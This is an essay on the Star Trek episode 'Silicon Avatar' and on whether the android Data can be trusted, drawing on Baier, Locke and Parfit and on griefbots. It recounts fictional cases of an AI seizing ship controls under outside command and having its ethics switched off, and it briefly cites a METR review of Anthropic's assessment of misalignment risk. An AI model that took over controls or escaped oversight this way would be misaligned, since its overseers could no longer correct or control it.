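# Star Trek: The Next Generation's "Silicon Avatar" and whether an android can be trusted

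## The story of the episode and how it was made

"Silicon Avatar" is the fourth episode of the fifth season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American science-fiction series (1987–1994) about the crew of the starship Enterprise in the twenty-fourth century. It first aired on 14 October 1991. The plot pairs the ship's android officer, Data, with Dr. Kila Marr, a scientist whose son died in the colony where Data was created. Marr suspects Data of helping the creature that killed her son. She then learns that Data carries the boy's journals and some of his memories, and by the end Marr herself has betrayed the mission. The story raises the questions of whether anyone can believe what an artificial mind says, what a dead person's memories amount to inside such a mind, and whether the mind is a person.

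The Enterprise is a ship of Starfleet, the exploration and defence service of the Federation, a union of planets. Captain Jean-Luc Picard commands it, with William Riker as first officer. Data, the second officer, is an android, a machine in human form, and says he has no feelings. The roboticist Noonien Soong built him and, earlier, Lore, a physically identical android who is a murderer. Brent Spiner plays both androids.

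### What happened on Omicron Theta

The backstory comes from "Datalore", a first-season episode that aired in January 1988. The Enterprise visits Omicron Theta, the planet where another starship's crew once found Data lying in the open. An Earth colony there had vanished twenty-six years earlier, and the planet now looks dead. Data holds the memories of all 411 colonists and doesn't know why, according to the plot summary in Memory Alpha, a fan-written Star Trek encyclopedia. The crew find Soong's hidden laboratory and assemble a second android from parts in a storage area.

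When Lore wakes, he tells the crew that he was built to replace the less perfect Data, but he admits to Data in private that he was built first. He says the colonists envied him and persuaded Soong to build a less perfect android. Lore then drugs Data and, as Data collapses, reveals that he had learned to communicate with the Crystalline Entity and had led it to the colony for revenge. The Entity is a huge spaceborne creature that strips whole worlds of life. Keith DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch of "Datalore" (2011) places this betrayal just before Lore's disassembly. Both androids survived the attack because neither was running when the Entity came. Posing as Data, Lore tries to feed it the Enterprise as well. Data fights him, a teenage crew member beams Lore into space, and the Entity leaves.

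The fourth-season episode "Brothers" revises one part of this account. According to the recap in Reactor's *Star Trek* (2012), Soong tells Data that the colonists had feared Lore more than they envied him, because Lore could not handle the emotions Soong had given him. This doesn't change the fact that an android with Data's face helped the Entity kill a colony, or that Data left that colony with its records in his memory.

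### The plot

Riker is on the planet Melona IV, helping to plan a new colony and arranging dinner with Carmen Davila, one of its leaders. Data and the ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, are there too. The sky darkens and the Entity appears. Data suggests sheltering in caverns to the east, and everyone runs for them while a beam from the Entity tears up the ground behind them. Davila turns back for an old man who has fallen, and the beam vaporises them both as Riker watches. The rest get inside, and Riker and Data seal the entrance with their hand weapons.

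The Enterprise is twenty-seven hours away when its sensors pick up the disturbance, and Picard increases speed twice. By the time a rescue party breaks through the rock, the air in the cave has almost run out. Outside, the once-green land is bare as far as anyone can see.

Starfleet sends Marr, a xenologist (a scientist who studies alien life) who has spent her career on the Entity. She describes it as an electromagnetic collector that turns organic matter into energy. Nobody had survived any of the eleven recorded attacks, so she is very interested in Riker's party, and in Data's presence among them for a different reason. Data suggests that the combination of two metals in the cave walls, kelbonite and fistrium, shielded the group. Kelbonite alone would not explain their survival, because colonists on another planet, Forlat III, had died while hiding in caves rich in it, according to TrekCore's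 *Episode Trivia*.

Picard assigns Marr to work with Data over her objections. Deanna Troi, the ship's counsellor, who can sense emotions, thinks he has rushed the decision. Picard replies that if Marr's discomfort will cloud her judgment, he needs to know now. In the cave, Marr accuses Data of collaborating with the Entity as Lore did. She tells him that her son Raymond, or Renny, died on Omicron Theta at sixteen, and promises to have Data taken apart piece by piece if she finds any proof that he did collaborate.

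Marr begins to change her mind about Data when he helps track the Entity. Back on the ship, he suggests scanning for gamma radiation, which reveals the antiprotons that the Entity sheds as it travels. The crew can then plot its course towards the Brechtian Cluster, which has two inhabited planets. Data credits the method to one of the Omicron Theta colonists. Marr knows that scientist's papers and has never seen the method in them. The scientist was still working on it at the colony, and Data knows it because he holds the colonists' logs, journals and some of their memories. DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch of "Silicon Avatar" (2012) includes this exchange, which shorter summaries leave out. It matters to the story because Marr learns from it that Data might also have records or memories of her son.

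Meanwhile, Marr has designed a modified torpedo to destroy the Entity, but Picard tells her that he means to talk to it first. She is appalled, but she agrees to help Data find a way to communicate with it.

Marr goes to Data's quarters, where he is playing the guitar, apologises for how she has treated him, and asks about Renny. She had feared that the boy blamed her, but Data can find no sign of it, and Renny was proud of her work. Then a distress call summons them to the bridge. The Entity has caught a freighter, the Kallisko, and the bridge crew listen as the people aboard die. A boarding party later finds nothing alive on the ship, and even the plants in its hold are gone. Marr cannot stop wondering whether Renny screamed like that. Riker, too, is shaken, and tells Picard that they should perhaps kill the Entity when they have the chance. Picard suspects that he is saying this because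 of Davila's death. Riker answers that he has lost people before, and leaves to write to Davila's family.

Marr and Data decide to communicate with the Crystalline Entity using pulses of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Marr writes the subroutine that will let them vary the pulses from the bridge. As they work, she asks Data for more about Renny and learns that he had a girlfriend. At her request, Data reads her one of Renny's journal entries in the boy's own voice.

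The crew start transmitting five light years short of the cluster, first at one pulse a second and then at ten. Something massive turns towards them, moving faster than light. The Entity stops beside the ship, and when the crew transmit twenty pulses a second, it sends a signal back. Data finds a pattern in the signal and starts to decipher it, and Picard is delighted.

Marr then changes the pulses to a continuous beam, and the Entity edges away. When she ignores Picard's order to go back to the pulses, he orders Data to shut the beam off, but Marr has locked the controls with an access code. The chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, finds a way round the lock a few seconds too late. The beam keeps getting stronger until the Entity shatters. Speaking to Data as if he were her son, Marr says she did it for him.

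Picard tells his security officer to take her to her quarters, but Data offers to go instead. Data has told her that his existence has no predetermined limit, which comforts her because she has come to think of Renny as living on in him. She begs Data in the last scene to tell her that Renny understands. In the closing lines, which IMDb's *Silicon Avatar* quotes at length, Data replies that her son would be very sad and says he cannot help her.

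### How the script came about

By the fifth season, the writing staff had decided to make no more sequels to old episodes. According to TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes*, Lawrence V. Conley, a young and inexperienced writer, came from Oregon by bus to pitch one anyway. Jeri Taylor, the staff writer who turned his story into a script, recalled that the staff also doubted whether to revive its monster, the Entity, which was "no one's favorite optical" (visual effect).

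The character of the mother won Taylor over. In remarks that Memory Alpha reprints from two books on the making of the series, she said that as a mother herself she could identify with the death of a child, the worst loss she could think of. She wanted to write about "a woman whose vendetta over the loss of her son ruined her".

The other attraction was Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851), which both Taylor and Michael Piller, who ran the writing staff, named as the model. Captain Ahab hunts the white whale that took his leg, and the hunt destroys him, his ship and nearly all his crew. Marr has also been hurt by the creature she hunts and is just as single-minded, and Picard even compares the Entity to a sperm whale, which eats cuttlefish by the million without being evil. But the writers made Marr a guest on Picard's ship rather than a captain like Ahab, whose crew follows his orders, and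 Picard tells her flatly that "We are not hunters". She can get her revenge only by deceiving the people she works with, so the plot becomes a story about betrayed trust, which is not the main subject of *Moby-Dick*. Marr also kills the Entity and has to go on living, whereas Ahab dies and the whale swims off.

Melville also has no character like Data. Taylor described the premise as an obsessed woman "whose son's consciousness was stored in Data", but the finished script doesn't go that far. On screen, Data has journals, logs and some memories, and he never claims to have Renny's consciousness. Marr comes to treat what he has as if it were her son's consciousness.

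By Taylor's account, nobody on the staff knew quite what the title "Silicon Avatar" meant, but they all liked it, and she thought it helped the story along. She preferred to define "avatar" as "a repository of knowledge", which makes Data the avatar because he holds what the colonists knew and wrote. This use of the word is unusual, and it implies only that Data stores knowledge. In Hinduism an avatar is a god who has come down to earth in bodily form, so a viewer who has that meaning in mind will hear a stronger claim in the title, that someone is present in Data.

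Spiner remembered a more mundane reason for making the episode when they did. Another script was running late, and "this script was ready to go, but it wasn't very remarkable". The production dates don't establish whether the episode was rushed. Taylor's final draft is dated 31 July 1991, and the director, Cliff Bole, began filming a week later, on 7 August. For "Datalore", only two days separated the last revised draft from the first day of shooting.

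Bole finished the main filming on 15 August. He shot the Melona IV scenes at the Golden Oak Ranch, a Disney property north of Los Angeles. The Entity was entirely computer-generated, which was still a novelty on television. For the devastation, the effects crew added eighteen-inch miniature trees to the foreground of the live footage and made the churning earth by blowing air up through a four-foot mesh tarp. Jason Marsden, who has no screen credit, supplied Renny's voice.

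### Reception

Critics have disagreed unusually widely about the episode. Tim Lynch, a Caltech graduate student who posted reviews of the series online, gave it 9.5 out of 10 in his review *Silicon Avatar* (1991). DeCandido gave it 2 when he rewatched it twenty-one years later.

Lynch gave the episode 7 for plot, 10 for the handling of the plot and 9 for characterization, then raised the total for Jay Chattaway's music and the effects. He would have given the plot a 10 if it didn't conflict with "Datalore", where Lore talks to the Entity and it plainly understands him. Here the crew treat communication with it as an open scientific problem. Lynch is right, and nothing in the plot explains the inconsistency. DeCandido found another conflict with "Datalore". Marr says she has studied the Entity ever since the colony's destruction, but it wasn't generally known what had destroyed the colony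 until the events of that episode.

DeCandido and Lynch disagree mainly about Marr. DeCandido thought she changes without explanation from loathing Data to being his best friend, and then to losing her mind. He also thought Taylor had made a habit, after two fourth-season episodes, of having middle-aged guest characters become unhinged by the loss of a relative. He said Ellen Geer played Marr with "all the subtlety of a nuclear explosion". Lynch, writing earlier, had already answered part of this. He thought Marr's warmth towards Data was real, but that she only pretended to accept Picard's plan so she could stay close enough to the Entity to kill it. The plot supports this reading, since she wrote the control program herself and had a lock ready. But it doesn't explain her collapse at the end, when she talks to Data as if he were Renny, and DeCandido's complaint is stronger there.

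Even Geer's admirers thought she overacted in places. Lynch found her last appeal to Renny slightly over the top. Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation* (2017), which gave the episode 4 out of 5, called her performance a tour de force but complained that she sometimes overperforms.

The people who made the episode were less enthusiastic than the critics who liked it. Rick Berman, the executive producer, had predicted before the broadcast that it would be wonderful. But Spiner said afterwards that he "didn't think it was a very good episode", and that if this was the end of the Entity's story, it was the wrong ending. Piller, who had loved the premise, wished the result had been more effective. Bole was satisfied on the whole, but he would have made Marr stronger in places and thought the ending was weak. He blamed some of that on length, saying it is hard to take a character all the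 way through such a change in forty minutes of film.

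## Is Marr right to distrust Data?

Marr suspects Data before she meets him. When Riker tells her he was on Melona IV during the attack, she asks whether "your android" was there too. Whether her later change of heart is believable depends partly on how good her reasons for suspecting him were.

### Trust and reliance

People can distrust both ladders and colleagues, but a ladder that breaks hasn't betrayed anyone. The philosopher Annette Baier explains the difference in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). To rely on someone is to count on them to behave in a certain way, for whatever reason, while to trust them is to count on their good will. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After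 a poisoning scare, shoppers may still buy food because they expect the new security guards to deter poisoners.

In Baier's account, one person trusts another with something, such as a child or a secret, and leaves them some discretion in looking after it. The discretion makes trust useful, since nobody can foresee everything a babysitter or surgeon will have to decide. It also makes trust dangerous, because the trusted person can abuse it and pass off the harm as an honest mistake.

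Data says he has no feelings, but people may still be able to trust him and not merely rely on him. If they could only rely on him, a treacherous Data would just be a faulty machine. Baier allows that people can trust firms and nations, which have no feelings either, and Data has a great deal of discretion. He is second officer of a starship, and on Melona IV he suggests the caves. If he is committed to protecting the people around him, that commitment can largely take the place of a human officer's good will. Marr herself treats him as more than a machine when she accuses him of "collaborating", since only something capable of loyalty could collaborate.

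Baier thinks trust is reasonable when people have good grounds for confidence in another's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will. Marr believes she has good grounds for expecting ill will from Data.

### The case against Data

Her argument, put in order, goes like this:

1. Lore betrayed Omicron Theta to the Entity.
2. Data has the same maker and the same body as Lore, so he is capable of the same thing.
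3. The Entity's recorded attacks left no survivors until Melona IV, where Data was present.
4. So Data was probably in contact with the Entity, which spared the cave because it wouldn't kill its ally.

Nobody disputes that Lore helped the Entity. But Marr also blames Data for Lore's later attempt to feed the Enterprise to it, as DeCandido's Reactor rewatch notes, even though Data opposed them both on that occasion.

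The shared maker and body are real too, but they are better evidence of what Data could do than of what he would choose to do. In *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, Grech, Scerri and Zammit trace the difference between the brothers to their ethical subroutines, the parts of the software by which an android determines right and wrong. Lore had trouble adapting to his, which forced Soong to begin work on Data. So Soong built Data in response to the same failing that Marr fears in him. DeCandido calls her logic "specious but understandable", which seems fair. The one other android of this design that Marr knows of is a mass murderer, so it would be odd if she weren't more wary of Data than of a human officer.

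The survivors are Marr's best evidence. Memory Alpha lists eleven earlier attacks without survivors, while Reactor counts Melona IV as one of the eleven. Either way, the attacks had left no survivors until Melona IV, the only one where Data was active. But his inactive body was on Omicron Theta when the Entity came, and the colonists there died. So the Entity doesn't spare people simply because they are near an android, and Marr has to suppose that Data was in contact with it, for which she has no evidence.

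Marr also has to consider Data's theory that the two metals in the cave walls shielded everyone. Data suggested this while the group was still trapped, before anyone knew how the attack would end, and he admitted that he wasn't certain. That makes it less suspicious that the innocent explanation comes from the suspect. Marr doesn't have to take his word that the metals are there, since she has her own scanner in the cave when she accuses him. It is harder for her to check whether the combination stops the Entity, because this is the only known case.

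Another possibility, raised in a fan discussion on the storytelling wiki TV Tropes, is that the Entity held off because it mistook Data for Lore. Marr would then be right that Data's presence saved the group but wrong that he had done anything to bring the Entity there. She treats these two claims as one, and Data dismisses the first too quickly when he says he can't see what effect his presence would have had.

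An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these rival explanations. Suppose Marr starts with a 10% suspicion that Data is guilty, and thinks there is an 80% chance of survivors if he is. If he is innocent, she puts the chance of survivors at only 5%, because the earlier attacks left none. Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. Data is guilty in 100 of them, and people survive in 80 of those. He is innocent in the other 900, and people survive in 45. Data is therefore guilty in 80 of the 125 cases with survivors, so Marr's suspicion rises from 10% to 64%.

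Now suppose the rock makes survival 80% likely even if Data is innocent. People then survive in 720 of the 900 innocent cases, so Data is guilty in 80 of the 800 cases with survivors. That is 10%, the same as Marr's starting estimate. The survivors are no longer evidence against him, because survival is equally likely whether he is guilty or innocent.

This matters even if Marr isn't sure about the rock. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the metals in it protect people from the Entity, the chance of survivors with an innocent Data is halfway between 5% and 80%, and she should put the chance that he is guilty at about 17%. That is still far too high to ignore in a senior officer on a mission to find the Entity. It would justify checking his communications and having someone else review his readings, but not the certainty with which Marr talks to him in the cave.

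### Data's defence

Data answers that his programming is "distinctly different" from Lore's and that collaboration is "impossible". Even if the first claim is true, the second doesn't follow, because two very different programs can both allow treachery. Marr also has only Data's word for both claims. An innocent Data would deny the charge, and so would a sensible guilty one. If both would say the same thing, his denial shouldn't change her estimate, so a suspicion of 64% should stay at 64%.

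Baier also says that most adults can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. The words reassure people who already trust the speaker, but others will want to know why they should. Riker has served with Data for years and could take his denial as reassurance, but Marr has just met him.

Marr can't judge whether Data is lying from his manner, one of the ordinary ways of judging a person. A human suspect might let something slip through anger or shame, and Marr seems to be trying to provoke this when she asks whether nothing she says hurts him. Data confirms that nothing does. Lynch, in his review *Silicon Avatar*, thought this a good use of the character, since only someone so unfeeling could avoid reacting to her accusations.

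Data's record is better evidence than a denial, because several years of loyal service are much harder to fake. A patient traitor might also serve well while waiting for his chance, so the strongest evidence comes from occasions when treachery would have been easy. One was Lore's attempt to feed the Enterprise to the Entity, when Data sided with the crew.

Marr never brings up one serious reason to distrust Data, though. In "Brothers" (1990), which aired a year before "Silicon Avatar", Data imitates Picard's voice, uses the captain's command code to take over the Enterprise's bridge, and flies the ship to Soong, who has summoned him. According to the Reactor recap, when Soong restores him, Data remembers nothing since the turbolift ride when he stopped mid-sentence.

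Data had no say in this, so it wasn't treachery. Once he is himself again, he begs Soong not to reactivate Lore. But it damages his defence more than a lie would have, because before Soong restored him, an honest Data could have been wrong about what he was doing and why. If somebody had taken control of him on Melona IV, he might sincerely deny that too. Nothing in "Silicon Avatar" suggests that anybody did, but Data can't rule it out from memory. He should have told Marr that collaboration was very unlikely and explained how she could check.

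"Descent", a two-part story from 1993, came too late to affect what Marr ought to have believed, but it does test Data's claim that collaborating with Lore would be "impossible". Lore switches off Data's ethical program and feeds him negative emotions. As Grech and colleagues describe it, Data then carries out dangerous experiments on La Forge, his closest friend, and no longer cares whether he hurts him. Picard appeals to the ethical program, asking Data how actions that it tells him are wrong could lead to a greater good. Data can therefore collaborate with Lore, and his assurance to Marr was true, at most, for as long as nobody tampered with his software.

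Grech and colleagues find the same weakness in another of the franchise's artificial minds, the holographic doctor of *Star Trek: Voyager*. After a rival crew deletes his ethical subroutines, he complains that anyone can turn him into Mr Hyde by flicking a switch. People can also change for the worse, but nobody can change them quite so quickly. Judging whether Data is safe therefore means asking both whether he would betray the crew, which is a matter of trust, and whether anyone has tampered with his software, which is closer to a matter of reliability.

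The same paper reports that in "Brothers" Lore learned he and Data weren't really different, which made him more bitter. This counts against Data's defence. Both claims can be true if the androids are alike in nearly everything except the ethical software, but then that software is all that separates Data from a murderer.

The sequel series *Star Trek: Picard* gives a different answer. By the episode "Surrender" (2023), Data and Lore share a single body, with a partition between their minds. The crew need Data to retake their ship, so they lower the partition and hope that he wins. DeCandido's *Consequences that Haven't Happened Yet* (2023) describes how Data wins by giving Lore the memories he is already stealing, including those of his cat, his poker games and his friendship with La Forge. By absorbing them, Lore in effect becomes Data, and the result is a new being with Data's compassion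 and some of Lore's snottiness. If Data's memories can change Lore this much, Data might have done better in the cave to talk about his life and the people he had served with than about his programming.

Evaluators of real AI systems now have to judge assurances of this kind. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the AI company Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned goals. The reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Marr can't rely on that reason, because Data is stronger than she is and thinks faster. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review of the risk assessment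 written by the company's own model, Claude, which is similar to asking Data whether he can be trusted.

### What changes Marr's mind

Not long after threatening Data, Marr tells him in a turbolift that she finds him comfortable to talk to. DeCandido, in his Reactor rewatch, found this "utterly unconvincing". He dates the change to when she realises that Data has her son's memories. Lynch attributes it more to their work together. Data helps her several times, above all by finding a method she had overlooked for tracking the Entity, and she seems to realise that he isn't much like Lore.

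The script makes it hard to choose between these explanations, because in the same few lines Data proves useful and reveals that he may have something of Renny's.

However, Data's help and Renny's journals are very different as reasons for trusting him. An ally of the Entity would want the trail to go cold, so Data's help in following it is evidence of innocence. Suppose, with more invented numbers, that a guilty Data would hand over a working method one time in five, and an innocent Data nine times in ten. Marr's suspicion of 64% would then drop to about 28%, even if she didn't count the rock as evidence. Renny's journals are no evidence about whose side Data is on, since a guilty Data would have them too. But they give Marr a strong motive for wanting him to be innocent, because she wants to know whether Renny blamed her and could hardly ask an accomplice in his murder.

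The tracking can explain why Marr stops accusing Data, but not the tenderness that follows, which her wish to reach her son explains better. When she visits his quarters, she apologises and asks about Renny in the same conversation. DeCandido is right that the change is very fast, but it is less mysterious than he suggests, because Marr has been grieving for more than twenty years and has just found the only source of news about her son.

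Lynch explained the suddenness of Marr's change in attitude toward Data by saying it was partly pretence. If he is right that Marr only played along with Picard's plan, she is deceiving Data while she is learning to trust him.

### The betrayal

Picard entrusts Marr with a way of talking to the Entity. Because she wrote the subroutine for the pulses, the crew let her adjust them. Baier worried about this kind of discretion, and Marr abuses it while appearing to do her job. At first the continuous beam could pass for another experiment.

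Marr might say that she was protecting people. After the Entity shatters, she remarks that it "will never hurt anyone again". Her case resembles Baier's example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. However good his intentions, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents left him in charge only of the child. Marr likewise knew that Picard had kept the decision about killing the Entity for himself.

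Baier also proposes a test for whether a relationship of trust is morally decent. The relationship shouldn't depend on threats or on one side's success in covering up breaches of trust. More generally, each side should be able to learn what the other is relying on without the relationship falling apart. Marr's dealings with the crew fail this test because she begins by threatening to have Data dismantled and, if Lynch is right, ends up relying on everyone's ignorance of what she intends. If Picard had known, he would have taken her off the bridge. Data does better, since he tells Marr openly what he has of Renny's and has no hidden purpose that would damage the relationship if she discovered it.

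The crew had better evidence against Marr than she had against Data. Her torpedo and her reaction to Picard's plan had already shown them what she wanted. Picard and Troi worried that her feelings would affect her judgment, but they were thinking of her hostility to Data. When that hostility faded, they seem to have taken the change as a sign that she could do the work. Even Troi doesn't realise that something is very wrong until the beam has begun to harm the Entity.

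Marr finally locks the controls with an access code, much as Data used a code to take over the bridge in "Brothers". Data was under Soong's control then and remembered nothing about it, whereas Marr knows what she is doing and says that it is for Renny. Picard orders Data to shut off the beam, but he can't because Marr, who thought he would betray them, has locked him out.

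## Do the colonists' memories keep anyone alive?

By the time the Entity shatters, Marr is speaking to Data as if he were her son, Renny. Whether Renny is present in any sense depends on what Data has stored of him, and the episode is vague about this.

It is easy to understand how the 411 colonists' logs and journals could be copied into a machine, but nobody explains what the memories are, how Soong got them out of the colonists' heads or how many of them are Renny's. Data treats the memories as separate from the journals, saying in his last speech that he is going by "his memories and his writing". In "Inheritance" (1993), he learns that his makers erased his own earliest memories and gave him the colonists' records instead.

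### What each scene shows

A library can store a diary without remembering anything in it, whereas someone who remembers an exam recalls sitting it. A mimic can copy a person's voice without having any of their memories, and even a mimic who had them all might still be somebody else. Marr starts by asking what Data has stored and ends by treating him as Renny, although Data does very little in between beyond storage and mimicry.

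When Data uses a dead colonist's unpublished work to track the Entity, he draws on a stored record. He credits the scientist, which he would have no reason to do if he remembered working out the method himself.

Data's answer about whether Renny blamed his mother also comes from searching the records. Marr had left the boy with a family called the Wallaces, and in Memory Alpha's summary her greatest sorrow is that he died before she came back to him. Data finds no sign of blame, but that is only reassuring if Renny wrote frankly. He seems to have done so, since he evidently recorded things he kept from Marr. She had known nothing about his girlfriend, and remarks that a boy's mother is the last person he would tell.

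The entry Data reads aloud is weaker evidence, because Renny addresses it to his mother. He writes that he thinks he did all right in his exams except for cellular biology, and that he is going on an archaeological dig. He tells her not to worry, because the Wallaces are looking after him, though they don't have her sense of humour. The entry ends "Mom… I miss you." A homesick boy writing to his mother might well leave out any resentment.

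In that scene Data imitates Renny's voice, but he is quoting him, and every "I" refers to Renny. Data does much the same in the series' first episode, when he plays back a speech by the alien Q, and nobody thinks Q is inside him. Renny's voice moves Marr to tears. Lynch wrote in his review *Silicon Avatar* that the scene made him feel her pain, and that through Data she can "in some respects" hear her son again. A tape recording of Renny would also let her hear him in those respects.

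The script never shows Data remembering Renny's life as his own. Outside the reading, he refers to Renny as "your son" and "he". This is more striking given "Inheritance", because a mind that had lost its own early memories and received other people's might easily have mistaken those for memories of its own childhood.

### Could Renny survive in Data?

Marr takes comfort in the thought that Renny will live for as long as Data functions. John Locke's account of personal identity gives this idea some support. In a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, Locke argued that consciousness makes someone the same person over time, whatever happens to the body. He imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the consciousness of the prince's past life with it. Everyone else would take the man for the cobbler, but he would be the prince, and answerable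 only for what the prince had done. On this view, Renny might be able to survive in Data.

But Locke's prince remembers the prince's life as his own, and Data doesn't remember Renny's life that way. Locke's test also has a flaw, which Thomas Reid described in 1785. Suppose a young officer captures a flag and still remembers being flogged as a boy. Years later, as an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general isn't the boy, which is a contradiction.

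Later philosophers repaired the theory by allowing chains of overlapping memories. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), also counted intentions, beliefs, desires and traits of character. He held that psychological continuity requires an unbroken chain in which at least half the usual number of these connections hold from each day to the next. He thought the cause of the continuity mattered little, so Data's being a machine would be no obstacle.

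It is hard to argue that Renny survives in Data, because Data has some of Renny's memories but almost nothing else of him. Renny was looking forward to a dig, had a girlfriend and couldn't see the point of cellular biology. Data isn't planning the dig, doesn't miss the girlfriend and doesn't share Renny's view of biology.

Parfit describes a very similar case. Surgeons copy some of a man's memories into the brain of a woman called Jane, who then seems to remember a visit to Venice that she never made. Because she knows about the operation, she can reasonably conclude that she is remembering something that happened to him, but she has no reason to conclude that she is him.

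If holding a few of someone's memories were enough to make Data that person, he would be Renny, the scientist who invented the tracking method, and everyone else whose memories he holds. Renny and the scientist would then be the same person, which is absurd. Marr could avoid this conclusion only by supposing that hundreds of separate people share Data's body.

The series had already shown a person sharing Data's body in "The Schizoid Man" (1989). A dying cyberneticist, Ira Graves, whom Reactor describes as irritable, sexist and cranky, moves his mind into Data, and Data begins to behave like him. Graves later transfers himself to the ship's computer, where his knowledge survives but his personality doesn't. When Taylor spoke of the son's "consciousness" being stored in Data, she was describing something like Graves's time in the android. Had the episode followed that idea, Renny could have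 answered his mother himself, but he would have spent decades confined to someone else's head. Her script gives Data something closer to what Graves left in the computer, which was his knowledge without his personality.

Two other episodes give Marr's idea more support. In "The Offspring" (1990), Data takes the memories of his dead daughter, an android called Lal, into his own brain and tells the crew that she is still here. So Data has talked about memories much as Marr does, although he took in Lal's programs too. In "Inheritance", a woman who believes she is Soong's human ex-wife, Juliana, turns out to be an android he built when the real Juliana was dying. She has Juliana's memories and character and thinks of them as her own, so Locke would have had to take her claim to be Juliana seriously.

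Even a complete copy would face an objection that Bernard Williams raised in the 1950s. If someone can copy a mind once, they can copy it twice, and two separate people can't both be Renny. In the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002), Data copies his memory into B-4, another of Soong's androids, shortly before he is destroyed. *It's Always Life or Death* (2023), a review of the *Star Trek: Picard* episode "The Bounty", explains that everything Data gave B-4 ends up in a new body, and points out that nobody mentions the colonists' journals. If the journals were part of the copy, Renny's diary was in two androids at once and then outlasted Data. A diary can exist in two places, but this duplication is a serious problem for the idea that Renny was alive in either android.

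Some philosophers hold instead that a person is a living human animal. On their view, Renny died with his body, and nothing Soong stored could have kept him alive.

Parfit offers Marr a smaller comfort. He came to think his death would break some of the connections between his life and the future but not all of them, since people would still remember him and his thoughts might influence theirs. This made death seem less bad to him. Marr could truthfully have said the same about Renny, whose jokes and worries she can now hear about for the first time, but she wants her son to answer her.

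### The last exchange

In the final scene, as quoted in IMDb's *Silicon Avatar*, Marr asks Data to tell her "that you understand, Renny". She wants to hear that he knows she did it out of love, to give him peace. She seems to want forgiveness, though she never uses the word.

Data can quote Renny only if Renny wrote something suitable. He can infer what Renny would have thought, but that would be his own opinion about a boy he knows from records. Or he can invent a reply and deliver it as Renny. Marr is asking for an invented reply, which Data could easily have given, since he has already spoken to her in Renny's voice once.

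Data looks for a quotation instead: "I do not find such a file in your son's journals, Doctor." The reply is true but odd, because Renny died decades before the Entity did and couldn't have written about its destruction. The missing file is therefore no evidence about whether he would have understood. Still, the reply reminds Marr that she is talking to someone who has her son's journals but isn't her son.

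Data then says he doesn't believe Renny would be happy, because the boy was proud of his mother's career as a scientist and she has now destroyed it. This time Data is speaking as himself, so Marr can dispute his opinion, which she could hardly have done if he had given it in Renny's voice.

Data's opinion is reasonable, but he has little evidence for it. He is predicting how a sixteen-year-old would feel about something that happened long after the boy's death. Renny also wrote his journals before the Entity attacked, and his last minutes might have changed his mind about what should happen to it. In Lynch's synopsis, Data says the boy would be sad about the loss of both the Entity and his mother's career. In the lines IMDb quotes, Data mentions only the career, which is the part he has evidence for.

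Lynch called the speech a condemnation that only someone as unfeeling as Data could have delivered, meaning it as praise. The speech is honest, since Data says what he believes and makes clear it is only a belief. It is also crueller than honesty required. Data knew that Renny had missed his mother and apparently hadn't blamed her for leaving, and he could have told her so again without pretending to be anyone. He could also have said that nobody knows what Renny would have thought of the killing. Instead he tells a woman who is falling apart that he can't help her and that her dead son would be very sad.

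In Data's defence, when Marr asked what Renny would think, she was no longer clear whether she was asking Data or Renny. She might have heard a gentle, evasive answer as Renny's agreement. But Data handles a similar problem more gently in "Inheritance", where he decides not to tell Juliana that she is an android, so he can evidently keep quiet to spare someone pain.

### Griefbots

Marr could now get the answer she wanted from a griefbot, a program that imitates a dead person using the records that person left. The early ones worked rather like Data's reading. According to Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda built a bot in 2016 that answered users with the most suitable sentences from her dead friend's messages. Two years later, the futurist Ray Kurzweil made a "Fredbot" that matched questions to quotations from his father's papers.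 A bot like this can choose a misleading quotation, but the dead person wrote every sentence. Kuyda's team later enabled her bot to compose new messages in her friend's style, and bots built on today's language models do this routinely.

The magazine's writer tried one, giving it about a dozen letters and e-mails from a father who had died twelve years earlier and a 100-word description of him. When asked why he had always been so selfish, the bot answered that he was used to fighting for what he wanted and hadn't known how to stop. The writer came away with more sympathy for the father, despite knowing that he hadn't said it.

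There is some evidence that this can help. Scientific American describes a 2023 study in which Anna Xygkou, a computer-interaction researcher, and her colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used such bots. The mourners rated the bots more highly than even close friends, partly because the bots never grew impatient with their grief. They also seemed to find socialising easier, although the researchers had expected them to withdraw from other people. Ten interviews are too few to establish how often griefbots help or harm, and none of the mourners was confused about what they were talking to. Marr isn't confused either when she asks Data to read in Renny's voice, but she is by the last scene, so we can infer little from the study about what a griefbot would have done for her then.

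The psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor says the brain treats a close relationship as permanent, so mourners have to learn slowly that the other person has gone, and a lifelike bot could make that harder. In an unpublished study by O'Connor and her colleagues, widows and widowers at first felt more grief than usual on days when they thought about their spouses. After two years, most of them felt less than usual on such days. Marr has had decades to grieve, but she has spent them studying the Crystalline Entity, which killed her son.

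Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, describe another risk that fits Marr better. Users may treat a bot's output as if it had the dead person's authority, and make decisions because "my AI mom said so". Marr goes further and acts for Renny without consulting even the imitation. She had Data and the journals at hand for most of the mission, and could have asked what Renny might have wanted before she killed the Entity. Spitale and Germani cite two *Star Trek* episodes as fiction that anticipated griefbots, "Inheritance" and "Whistlespeak" (*Star Trek: Discovery*, 2024), but don't discuss "Silicon Avatar".

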